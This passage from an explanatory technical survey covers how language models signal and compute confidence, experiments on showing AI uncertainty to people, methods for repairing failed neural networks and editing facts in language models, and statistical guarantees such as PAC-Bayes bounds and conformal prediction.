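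Anthropic's 2025 circuit study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a similar arrangement. Features for "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and a familiar name activates other features that suppress them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologizes when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

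This arrangement can fail when the model recognizes a name but hasn't learned the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper he did not write. Features for known names were weakly active, and suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features, so the model apparently answered because the name was familiar. The account is incomplete because the researchers needed unusually strong interventions, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

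### How confidence reaches the output

Other mechanisms adjust how spread out the token probabilities are. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes entropy neurons, which have little direct effect on which token is most likely. They act through layer normalization, which rescales a vector of activations to a standard size. For example, suppose the final activations are (3, 0) and only the first number affects the logits. Dividing by the vector's length, 3, gives (1, 0). If an entropy neuron adds 4 to the second number, the length becomes 5, and the first number shrinks to 0.6 after division. A logit gap of 2 would then become 1.2, and with two possible tokens the confidence would fall from 0.88 to 0.77. The effect resembles temperature scaling, but the model can vary it from token to token.

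The same paper describes token-frequency neurons, which move the output toward or away from the overall frequency of each token in text. When the context gives a model little information about the next token, common words are a reasonable guess. Both kinds of neuron regulate uncertainty about the next token, not about whether a whole answer is true.

Confidence that a model states in words has a different origin. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model works out its confidence rating only when asked or has already stored it. In the paper's prompts, a line break follows the answer, then instructions for rating confidence, then a colon, after which the model states its rating. A model processes text in order, so its processing at the line break can't depend on the later request for a rating.

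In Gemma 3 27B, the signal was already present at the line break. Changing the activations there raised or lowered the stated confidence, while the same change one token later had no effect. When Kumaran and colleagues moved activations from the line break of a low-confidence case to the line break of a high-confidence case, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Preventing the final colon from drawing directly on the question and answer had no more effect than a control. The model therefore seems to evaluate its answer automatically and retrieve the result later.

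The stored signal is more than a summary of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. But stated confidence was slightly worse than the average token log probability at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

In smaller models, stated confidence leaves out much of the information that the activations contain about whether an answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. On the same questions, probes of their activations predicted correctness with AUROCs of about 0.6 to 0.8.

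### Does explained uncertainty improve decisions?

Experiments on people's decisions have mostly tested the effect of showing uncertainty, not of explaining the reasons for it. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 US adults to judge whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), not a neural network. It was right on 32 of the 40 cases. For its eight mistakes, the researchers chose four cases where it was overconfident and four where its confidence was suitably low.

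One group worked without the AI, and four saw its predictions with different amounts of information. One display gave the AI's accuracy on similar people, such as 82.5%. To calculate this, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the AI would be wrong, and used the tree's branches to group similar cases. The last three columns of the table give the odds that participants followed the AI, relative to the group that saw only its predictions. If that group followed the AI 80% of the time, doubling the odds would raise this to 89%.

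| Information shown | Share correct | AI right | AI wrong, low confidence | AI wrong, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.780 | | | |
| Prediction only | 0.790 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 0.796 | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Prediction and confidence | 0.825 | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 0.815 | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI, and only they beat the AI's score of 0.80. The gain was less than two extra correct answers out of 40. Both displays helped people reject the AI's low-confidence mistakes but made them more likely to accept its overconfident ones. Displaying uncertainty can therefore do harm when the uncertainty estimate is wrong.

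The experiment can't show which of the two displays is better at exposing mistakes. Behzad and colleagues chose cases in which both figures fell on the same side of 80%, and found no significant difference between the two groups when the AI was wrong. Neither display gave a reason for the doubt. The researchers considered showing participants the path through the decision tree, but decided it would be too much information.

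*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies these results to doctors and describes accuracy on similar cases as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The original figures don't support this. In those cases, people who saw the accuracy on similar cases had 1.88 times the odds of following the AI compared with people who saw only its prediction. The participants also learned the correct answer after every case, which gave them a chance to discover when to distrust the AI, whereas a doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right.

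## Repairing a network that has failed

Temperature scaling corrects a network's confidence but doesn't change its answers. If an X-ray network diagnoses pneumonia because of a hospital's stamp, the developer has to change the answers too. A repair is a change to a trained network that is meant to correct known failures without changing its other behavior.

A repaired network must be right on the cases that failed. It should also be right on similar cases, since a hospital gains little if the network handles only the 20 stamped films in a complaint. And it should behave as before on everything else. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) call these three requirements efficacy, generalization and locality. They measure the damage from a repair as drawdown, the fall in accuracy on inputs unrelated to the failure.

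Drawdown can understate the damage. If a repair corrects 50 answers out of 1,000 and breaks 50 others, accuracy stays the same, but doctors who knew the old network's weak points now face 50 unfamiliar mistakes. Some evaluators therefore also count regressions, which are answers that were right before the repair and wrong after it.

### Retraining

The most direct repair is to add the failed cases, with correct answers, to the training data and retrain the network. This can take days or weeks for a large network, and the original data may no longer be available, for example because a hospital had to delete patient records. Retraining can also change the network in unintended ways.

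Fine-tuning needs less computation because it continues training from the existing parameters, using only a small set of new cases, but the network can forget what it learned before. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this on SqueezeNet, a small image classifier that was right on 93.6% of ordinary photographs in nine classes but only 18.6% of 752 photographs from a collection that image networks commonly get wrong. After fine-tuning, it classified all 752 correctly, but its accuracy on the ordinary photographs fell by 13.4 or 15.4 percentage points, depending on the settings. A more cautious version, which changed one layer and stopped early, did not reduce accuracy on the ordinary photographs but left accuracy on the difficult ones below 20%.

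Last-layer retraining freezes every layer except the last. Suppose the last layer computes the pneumonia logit as 1.0 × (cloudy lung) + 2.0 × (stamp), where the two features come from earlier layers. The developer collects films on which the stamp is equally common for every disease and refits the last layer on them. On these films the stamp doesn't help predict the disease, so its weight moves toward 0. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson showed in 2022 that this method could match more elaborate ones on standard tests with misleading backgrounds. The method works only if the earlier layers already represent the lung well and someone has identified the stamp as the problem.

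### Searching for a few weights to change

Other methods assume that a small number of weights cause the failure. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, describe how they used such a method at Fujitsu:

1. For each weight in a chosen layer, calculate how much it contributes to the next layer and how strongly the loss depends on it. Do this separately for images the network got wrong and images it got right.
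2. Select the weights that rank high on both measures for the wrong answers but not for the right ones.
3. Try many new values for these weights at once, and repeatedly move the candidates toward the best ones found so far.
4. Score each candidate by the share of failures it repairs plus α times the share of right answers it preserves, with smaller terms for the loss.

The constant α determines how much damage the search will accept. Suppose there are 10 failed images and 500 correct ones, and α is 6. Repairing one failure adds 0.1 to the score, while breaking one correct answer subtracts 6/500 = 0.012. If we ignore the loss terms, a candidate that repairs one image and breaks eight still improves the score. With 1,000 correct images, the penalty for each broken answer falls to 0.006. This may be why Nakagawa and colleagues saw more regressions when they doubled the number of correct images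 in the search.

They applied the method to a classifier of car images, trying 66 combinations of settings ten times each. A larger α led to fewer regressions but also fewer repairs. When they required that no individual answer get worse in either the training or the test data, the search typically repaired 0 or 1 images. For partly hidden cars, it never avoided regressions completely.

### A comparison of 16 methods

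Most repair methods have been hard to compare because their inventors used different networks and data, and sometimes tested a repaired network on the same images they had used to repair it. You, Mo and colleagues tested 16 methods under the same conditions in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (December 2025). They used five image classifiers, from an 8-layer network for handwritten digits to a 249-layer network for ImageNet. For each classifier, they kept separate images for training, repair, choosing the best repaired version, and the final test, and they ran every method three times.

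Six of the methods retrain or fine-tune the whole network, two work on particular layers, and eight change selected weights. The repair rate is the share of wrong test answers that become right after repair. It measures generalization because the test images were not used in the repair.

| What the method changes | Average repair rate | Average relative change in accuracy | Test images that went from right to wrong |
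|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Particular layers | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Selected weights | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

These averages make the methods look better than they are because they leave out the 17 combinations of method and classifier, out of 80, in which the method could not run or reduced accuracy by more than 10%. The method repaired more than 5% of the mistakes without any loss of accuracy in only 11 of the remaining 63 combinations. Ten of those 11 used methods that change the whole network.

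The success of a repair depended heavily on the size of the network. Apricot trains many copies of a network on parts of the data and moves the weights toward the copies that get a failed case right. It repaired over 70% of the mistakes on handwritten digits but only 2.62% on a harder set of photographs, and on ImageNet it ruined the network. It is also slow, taking 227 hours on CIFAR-10. HUDD was more dependable. It groups the failures by their internal heat maps and retrains the network on images similar to each group. This raised accuracy by about 5% on one data set, but it made every network more vulnerable to small malicious changes in the input.

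Stronger repairs also broke more correct answers. On a version of CIFAR-10 with both color and gray images, one retraining method repaired 36.49% of the mistakes. The original network was wrong on about 34.5% of the images, so the method corrected roughly 12.6% of the test set. But it also introduced errors on another 12.4%, so accuracy barely changed. A method that made only tiny changes broke no correct answers, but it repaired no mistakes on four of the five data sets.

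One partial remedy is to keep the original network and average its probabilities with those of the repaired one. In an example from You and colleagues, this reduced regressions and other side effects while accuracy stayed fairly high. However, it requires running two networks and doesn't remove the cause of the side effects.

### Repairs with a proof

Unlike the retraining methods, Sotoudeh and Thakur's method can guarantee in advance that a particular failure will disappear. If no such repair exists in the chosen layer, the method proves that none exists.

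The main obstacle is that a weight in an early layer affects both the size of the values that reach later layers and which ReLU units are on. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(wx − 1) outputs 1 when w = 1 and x = 2. Reducing w to 0.5 lowers the output to 0, and reducing it further has no effect because the unit is now off. In a network with thousands of units, the output changes slope at so many points that finding the smallest weight change that repairs the network is infeasible.

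Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore make two copies of the network. The activation copy keeps the original weights and determines which units are on. The value copy computes the answer using that pattern, and the repair changes only the value copy. In the example, the unit now stays on at x = 2 whatever happens to w in the value copy, so its output is 2w − 1, which is a straight line in w. More generally, if Δ is the list of changes to the weights of one layer, then

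new output at x = N(x) + JₓΔ

where N(x) is the original output and Jₓ contains the slopes of the output with respect to those weights. For ordinary networks this formula is only an approximation, but for the decoupled network it is exact. A requirement such as "the tuberculosis logit must be at least as large as the others" becomes a set of linear inequalities in Δ. Finding the smallest Δ that satisfies them is a linear program, a standard problem that existing software solves efficiently.

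The simplest example is a network that computes y = w × ReLU(x) with w = 1. At x = 2 it outputs 2, but suppose y must not exceed 1 there. The repair must satisfy

(1 + Δ) × 2 ≤ 1

so Δ can be at most −0.5, and the smallest change is exactly −0.5. The repaired network outputs 0.5x for every positive input. Its output at x = 1 falls from 1 to 0.5, and its output at x = 10 falls from 10 to 5, although nobody had asked for either change. Only zero and negative inputs are unaffected. If the developer also required an output of at least 0.8 at x = 1, Δ would have to be at least −0.2. No number is both at least −0.2 and at most −0.5, so the program would report that no repair is possible.

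The method can also repair infinitely many inputs at once. Changing the value copy doesn't move a ReLU network's linear regions, and the output stays linear within each one. So if the output meets a linear requirement at every corner of a region, it meets the requirement throughout the region. Sotoudeh and Thakur used this to repair a digit classifier on every point of 100 lines, each running from a clean image to a foggy version of it, by imposing the requirement at only 16,024 points. In practice, they could compute the regions only along lines and on planes. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs, they repaired ten two-dimensional slices of the input space.

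On SqueezeNet, the method found a repair for all 752 difficult photographs in seven of the ten layers it tried. It proved that no such repair existed in two others and ran out of time on the last. The best repair took eight and a half minutes and reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points, much less than fine-tuning did. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose the best layer using the same photographs on which they report this loss, which favors their method somewhat. The repair of the aircraft network also corrected 94.7% of 5,466 similar failures outside the ten slices and broke none of 5,466 correct answers, while fine-tuning broke 650.

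The results on foggy digits are less favorable:

| Repair, using 100 lines | Gain on other foggy digits | Loss on clean digits |
|---|---|---|
| Provable repair, second layer | 42.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Provable repair, last layer | 46.0 points | 5.9 points |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 60.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 37.7 points | 31.4 points |

With a good learning rate, fine-tuning generalized better than either provable repair, and it took 1.6 seconds. The proof guarantees the correct answer along the 100 lines but does not cover other images.

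### Local patches

Sotoudeh and Thakur minimize the change in the weights, but a small change in the weights can greatly affect the output, as at x = 10 in the example. Fu and Li (2021) make this objection in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*. They also object that decoupling doubles the number of parameters and can make the output jump. For example, if w falls from 1 to 0.5 in the value copy of the unit ReLU(wx − 1), the activation copy still turns the unit on at x = 1, where its output drops from 0 to −0.5.

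REASSURE leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small patch network to its output. It first finds the linear region that contains the failed input. It then uses a linear program to find the smallest linear correction that makes the output acceptable throughout that region. Finally, it in effect multiplies the correction by a support network that outputs 1 inside the region and falls quickly to 0 outside it.

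Suppose a larger network also outputs x for inputs near 2, but the linear region around 2 runs only from 1.5 to 2.5. Subtracting 1.5 keeps the output at or below 1 throughout this region. If the support network falls to 0 within 0.1 of the edges, inputs below 1.4 or above 2.6 keep their original outputs. The output at x = 1 stays at 1, whereas the other method would have halved it. For y = ReLU(x), a patch would be no more local than the other method, since all the positive inputs form a single linear region.

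Fu and Li proved that REASSURE can always find a patch. If the patch's edges are steep enough, it changes only the repaired region and those touching it, and it does not make a correct neighboring region incorrect. Patching a second failure therefore can't undo the first repair.

But a patch this local does little for similar cases elsewhere. Fu and Li repaired mistakes from the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Repairing 100 of them raised the network's accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%, which is the gain from those 100 images alone, so the patches had no net effect on the other test images.

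Large networks are also difficult to repair this way, because a region in a high-dimensional input space can have a huge number of boundaries. For an ImageNet classifier, Fu and Li attached the patches to a late layer. This still required about 500,000 extra parameters, and the repairs were now local in the network's internal features, so they could affect images that look quite different from the one being repaired. After 50 repairs, accuracy had fallen from 83.1% to 81.3%. REASSURE also needs at least three fully connected layers in a row, so You and colleagues could apply it to only two of their five classifiers.

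The number of repairs also affects whether a method is practical. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on two fully connected networks and a convolutional network for handwritten digits. On the larger fully connected network, REASSURE took 1.4 to 2.1 hours for 200 repairs. With 500 or more, it exceeded the 10,000-second limit or ran out of memory. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method finished 1,000 repairs on that network, but accuracy on other digits fell by 1.9 to 23.6 points, depending on the size of the neighborhood the repair was meant to protect around each image.

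PatchPro, Chi and colleagues' method, trains a separate patch for each of these neighborhoods. It uses a verification tool to calculate an upper limit on how badly the network could behave anywhere in the neighborhood, and trains the patch until that limit is acceptable. When the network is in use, a program checks whether each new input lies in a repaired neighborhood and, if so, switches on the patch for it. Making 1,000 repairs took 12 to 21 minutes and did not reduce accuracy. For inputs outside the repaired neighborhoods, the program applies patches made for images in the same predicted class, but there is no proof that this works. The guarantee also does not cover large networks, where PatchPro patches a late layer and estimates the neighborhood from samples.

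### Editing facts in language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem when a model has learned something false or out of date. Model editing changes a small part of the network so that it gives a new answer to one kind of question. Most current methods are based on ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022.

These methods treat one layer's table of weights, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of activations that enters the layer at the last token of a name, and the value Wk is what comes out. A standard test case concerns the actress Danielle Darrieux. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, use it to explain the procedure for changing her native language from French to English:

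1. Run the model on "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and record the key k at the end of her name.
2. Search for a value m that would make the model continue with "English" if it replaced Wk.
3. Find a change Δ to the weights that turns k into m while keeping the values for other keys nearly the same.

The last step minimizes

‖(W + Δ)k − m‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖(W + Δ)kⱼ − mⱼ‖²

where the kⱼ are keys for unrelated text, the mⱼ are their present values, and λ sets how strongly to protect them. ROME changes one fact at a time in a single layer and requires the new value to be exact. MEMIT, from 2023, changes many facts at once and spreads the update over several layers.

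AlphaEdit, from 2025, adds a stricter constraint, allowing only changes that preserve the values of a set of protected keys. For example, suppose a key has two numbers, a value has one, and W = (1, 1). The key to edit is (1, 1), whose value should rise from 2 to 5. The smallest change is Δ = (1.5, 1.5), but this also raises the value of a protected key (1, 0) from 1 to 2.5. AlphaEdit would use Δ = (0, 3), which gives the edited key its new value and keeps the protected key's value at 1. This change is larger overall, and it raises the value of an unprotected key such as (0, 1) by 3 instead of 1.5.

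#### Finding a fact and changing it

The ROME paper chose the layer with a method called causal tracing. It added noise to the name in the prompt so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations one place at a time. If restoring an activation brought the right answer back, the paper concluded that the fact was stored nearby.

Hase and colleagues tested that conclusion in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If it were right, edits should work best in the layers where tracing had located the fact. They found almost no relationship between tracing results and editing success, and could change facts by editing layers far from the traced location. They then tried several other versions of the editing task. Tracing results helped predict success in only one, and even there, knowing which layer had been edited was far more informative.

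The tracing results could still be right. A later layer can override information from an earlier one, so a layer can be a good place to change an answer even if the fact is stored elsewhere. A successful edit is therefore not evidence that the edited layer stores the fact, and a good explanation of a failure may not identify the best place to repair it.

#### Negations and true-or-false questions

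Editing methods often score above 90% on standard tests, whose prompts use nearly the same words as the edit. Liu and colleagues also tested negated prompts, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", for which the new answer is wrong. They used each of nine methods to make 2,000 edits to two models from 2024, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and measured how often the edited models gave the new answer to the original prompt and to its negation. The table gives the results for AlphaEdit on Llama 3.

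| Data set | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% |

Editing a model with the negated sentence had much the same effect. On Multi-Counterfact, models edited to complete "is not" with the target answer also gave that answer after "is" in 83.0% of cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edit links a name to a word, such as "Darrieux" to "English", largely regardless of the words between them. On Wiki-Counterfact, however, none of the nine methods gave the new answer to more than 8.2% of the negated prompts on Llama 3, which doesn't support their description of the failure as a collapse on all four data sets. Language models have also long mishandled "not", so some of the failures may not come from editing.

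Their second test uses no negation. The model is given a statement of the new fact and has to label it true or false, so the right reply no longer contains the edited word. With AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5, the success rate on Multi-Counterfact fell from 86.0% to 31.2%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model rejected the statement more often than chance, as if it still had the old fact.

#### Generating an answer and choosing it

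*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the scoring method affects how successful an edit appears. Many evaluations use teacher forcing, in which the program supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer. If the answer is "John Russell Hind", the model has to produce "Hind" after the program has given it "John Russell". A more realistic test lets the model write the whole answer. Gu and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions that list both the model's old answer and the new one.

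Three methods were each used to insert 1,000 correct facts into Llama 3. The table shows how often the model gave or chose the new answer.

| Method | With teacher forcing | Writing the whole answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

Teacher forcing exaggerates the success of all three methods and also raises the unedited model's score. The methods differ more in the multiple-choice column. RLEdit and UltraEdit made the model write the new answer far more often but hardly changed which answer it chose, a result Gu and colleagues call surface compliance. Only AlphaEdit had a large effect on both what the model wrote and what it chose.

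They also tested whether an edit can be reversed. After the first round, they edited the same 1,000 facts to false answers and then back to the true ones. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the current target 79.4% of the time after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third. Editing the facts back to the true answers did not return the rate to 79.4%, which matters for a model that needs regular updates.

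### Stability over many edits

The early methods worked best for a few edits, because each update disturbs the results of earlier ones. Several newer methods address this problem. AlphaEdit's constraint is meant to prevent the disturbance, and RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to find updates that preserve earlier edits. UltraEdit, which Gu and Huang helped to develop, has been used to make a million edits to a model.

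This stability is a real advance, but it can partly reflect how little each edit changes. In tests by Gu and colleagues, UltraEdit changed the model's probabilities for unrelated answers less than half as much as AlphaEdit did. Another language model judged the edited model's answers to unrelated questions 44.6% accurate, compared with 44.4% for the unedited model. But UltraEdit also did the least to make the new answers more probable than the old ones. AlphaEdit did the most, but the model's scores on general tests of knowledge and language fell steadily as its edits accumulated. Repairs to image classifiers show the same trade-off, with the gentlest introducing the fewest new mistakes but also correcting the fewest existing ones.

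The evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, so larger models may respond differently. For many uses, an alternative is to put the correct information in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. When Gu and colleagues added a short passage supporting the correct answer, the unedited model chose that answer 88.5% of the time, more often than any edited model did without the passage.

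## Guarantees that rest on sampled data

A hospital that has repaired its X-ray network still needs to know how often the network will be wrong about new patients. Statistical methods can bound that error rate for any network, if the test cases come from the same population as the cases in use. These bounds apply to averages over many cases, while a guarantee for every input in a region requires a mathematical proof about the network.

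### Error bounds from a fresh test set

Suppose a network makes no errors on 3,000 new cases, drawn independently from the population it will serve. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.000998. A higher error rate would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. For any test with no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

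A low average error rate can hide a serious fault. If one patient in 2,000 has a pacemaker and the network is always wrong about these patients, the errors add only 0.05 percentage points to the error rate. A test of 3,000 patients also has a 22% chance of including nobody with a pacemaker.

If 20 networks take the same test and the developer picks one with a perfect score, there are 20 chances for a bad network to pass. To keep the total risk at 5%, the developer can allow each network a 0.25% risk of passing by luck, which raises the limit on the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

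### Bounds that reuse the training data

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this correction to every network that training could have produced. Before seeing the data, the developer divides the allowed risk among the possible networks, with larger shares for simpler ones. In a common version, each extra bit needed to describe a network halves its share. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains that even a very large model can have a strong guarantee if it has low training error and a small compressed size. The developer can calculate the bound from the training data, without setting any examples aside.

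Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply this to language models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. They freeze an existing judge and train only an adapter, a small set of changes to its weights. Because the judge existed before the new data, only the adapter's length counts. If the adapter makes no errors on n training examples, their formula limits the error rate, with 95% confidence, to

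1 − exp(−[c ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n)) / 0.05)] / n)

where c is the adapter's length in bits plus a small overhead. For one judge with 8 billion parameters, the smallest adapter took up 576 bits, of which 512 stored a separate scale for each of the 32 layers. Sharing one scale among all the layers reduced the total to 80 bits. With 3,000 training examples and no errors, the limit would be 13% for the longer adapter and 2.3% for the shorter one, compared with 0.1% for a perfect score on 3,000 fresh cases. In tests with five judges and four data sets, the shared scale always gave the tightest bounds, and the complexity of the adapter mattered more than the size of the judge.

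Bounds for large models are now fairly tight, but only when training changes the model very little. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained billion-parameter models on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Their guaranteed accuracy was within 6% to 11% of the measured accuracy. To achieve this, they transferred what an ordinary fine-tuned model had learned into an update that was on average 14,796 times more compressible and kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy.

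The guarantee applies to the compressed model, not the original. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) raises this objection to an earlier bound for Llama 2, which held only for a version with weights rounded to 2 bits. Zhu and colleagues also show that the complexity penalty disappears when fresh labeled data are available. PAC-Bayes bounds are therefore most useful when labels are too scarce to set some aside for testing.

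### Split conformal prediction

An error rate describes the network as a whole, but a doctor may want to know which diagnoses are plausible for one patient. Conformal prediction turns a network's output into a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, called the coverage. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed it between 1996 and 1999, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

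The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained network. To miss the correct answer in at most a share a of cases, a developer takes four steps:

1. Freeze the network, and collect n labeled examples that played no part in its training.
2. Score the correct answer to each example, giving higher scores to answers that the network considers less likely. A simple score is 1 minus the network's probability for that answer.
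3. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up, and use the k-th smallest score as the threshold.
4. For a new input, score every possible answer and include each one that scores no higher than the threshold.

With n = 19 and a = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. Suppose this is 0.80. If the X-ray network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.66, tuberculosis 0.24 and lung cancer 0.10, their scores are 0.34, 0.76 and 0.90. The set contains pneumonia and tuberculosis.

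The proof of coverage assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy this assumption. If the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is ranked among the 19 calibration scores from lowest to highest, and there are no ties, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The set contains the true diagnosis when this score is below the threshold, which is the 18th-lowest calibration score. That happens when at most 17 calibration scores are below it, which means its rank is 18 or lower. The coverage is therefore 18/20, or 90%.

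In general, the coverage is k/(n + 1), and ties can only raise it. Without ties, it exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), as *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) also shows. With fewer than nine examples and a = 0.1, k is larger than n, so the set has to include every answer. The proof doesn't require the network to be accurate or calibrated, but a poor network needs larger sets than a good one to achieve the same coverage.

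The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over patients. In *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) warn that a developer who asks for 90% coverage may get closer to 85% if the calibration set is small. With 19 independent examples, there is an 8% chance that the true coverage is below 80%. With 1,000, it will usually be within 2 percentage points of the target. Full conformal prediction uses all the labeled data for both training and calibration, but it has to refit the model for every candidate answer to every new input. The paper's method makes this practical for 1,000 classes by first ruling out unlikely classes and then refitting only a simple classifier on top of a frozen network.

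The choice of score affects the size of the sets. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, compared the simple score with two others. The cumulative score adds up the probabilities of all answers at least as likely as the one being scored, which gives 0.66, 0.90 and 1.00 in the X-ray example. The third score adds a penalty for low-ranked answers. The table shows their results for a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet with a coverage target of 90%. The gap is the average distance between coverage and the target in the 5% of classes where that distance was largest.

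| Score | Average set size | After temperature scaling | Gap in worst classes | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus probability | 1.95 | 1.92 | 23.1 points | 23.9 points |
| Cumulative | 6.34 | 11.1 | 16.0 points | 13.8 points |
| Cumulative with penalty | 2.71 | 4.30 | 17.6 points | 15.2 points |

Overall coverage was within 0.1 points of the target in every case. Temperature scaling reduces calibration error, but here it made the sets from both cumulative scores much larger while making coverage slightly more even.

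### Average coverage and coverage for each patient

The guarantee concerns only the average over all cases, so the gaps of 14 to 24 points in some classes do not violate it. If 5% of a clinic's patients are under 25, a method with 95% coverage could miss the truth for every one of them and for nobody else. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) found a milder version of this in pictures of seven skin conditions. Coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for all the other classes, including melanoma.

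Ideally, coverage would be 95% for patients with exactly the same measurements as the one in the clinic. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution of the data. If measurements are continuous, no earlier patient had exactly the same ones, and the relationship between measurements and outcome could jump at that point. When the outcome is a number, a method that allows for every such jump must produce intervals with infinite average length.

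In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) asked whether it would help to weaken the requirement to 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however the group is defined. A crude way to meet this requirement is to run ordinary conformal prediction at 99.5%. Misses then make up at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fell in one group of 10%, its miss rate would be 0.005/0.10 = 5%.

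Barber and colleagues proved that no method can produce intervals that are essentially shorter on average than those from this crude solution. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution, 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals. Protecting every group of 1% would require 99.95% intervals, which are 78% wider than 95% intervals.

Guarantees for a few groups chosen in advance are still possible. For example, a developer can calculate a separate threshold for each age band from that band's calibration examples alone. If a band has fewer than 19 examples, 95% coverage requires including every possible answer, and a stable threshold requires many more than 19. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that calibrating each group separately is difficult for rare diseases and for combinations of attributes such as sex and skin color.

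### Risk control and selective prediction

Some mistakes are matters of degree. If a network outlines a tumor on a scan, the harm depends on how much of the tumor it leaves out. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, limits the average of any loss that lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as the output grows. The developer makes the outlines more generous until

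(L₁ + … + Lₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ a

where Lᵢ is the share of the tumor missed on calibration scan i. The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new scan. With 99 scans and a limit of 10%, the losses may add up to at most 9, an average of 9.1%. If the loss is 1 for a missed answer and 0 otherwise, the rule is the same as split conformal prediction. With 19 examples and a = 0.1, it allows one miss, which puts the threshold at the 18th smallest score.

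In selective prediction, the network answers only the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person, to limit the error rate among its answers. Some researchers have tried to do this by accepting only conformal sets that contain a single answer, which Mehrtens and colleagues consider a misuse of the method. Suppose that, for a yes-or-no diagnosis, 80% of patients get a single correct answer, 10% a single wrong one and 10% both answers. Coverage is 90%, and 89% of the single answers are right. But if 90% of patients get both answers and 10% get a single wrong one, coverage is still 90% and all the single answers are wrong.

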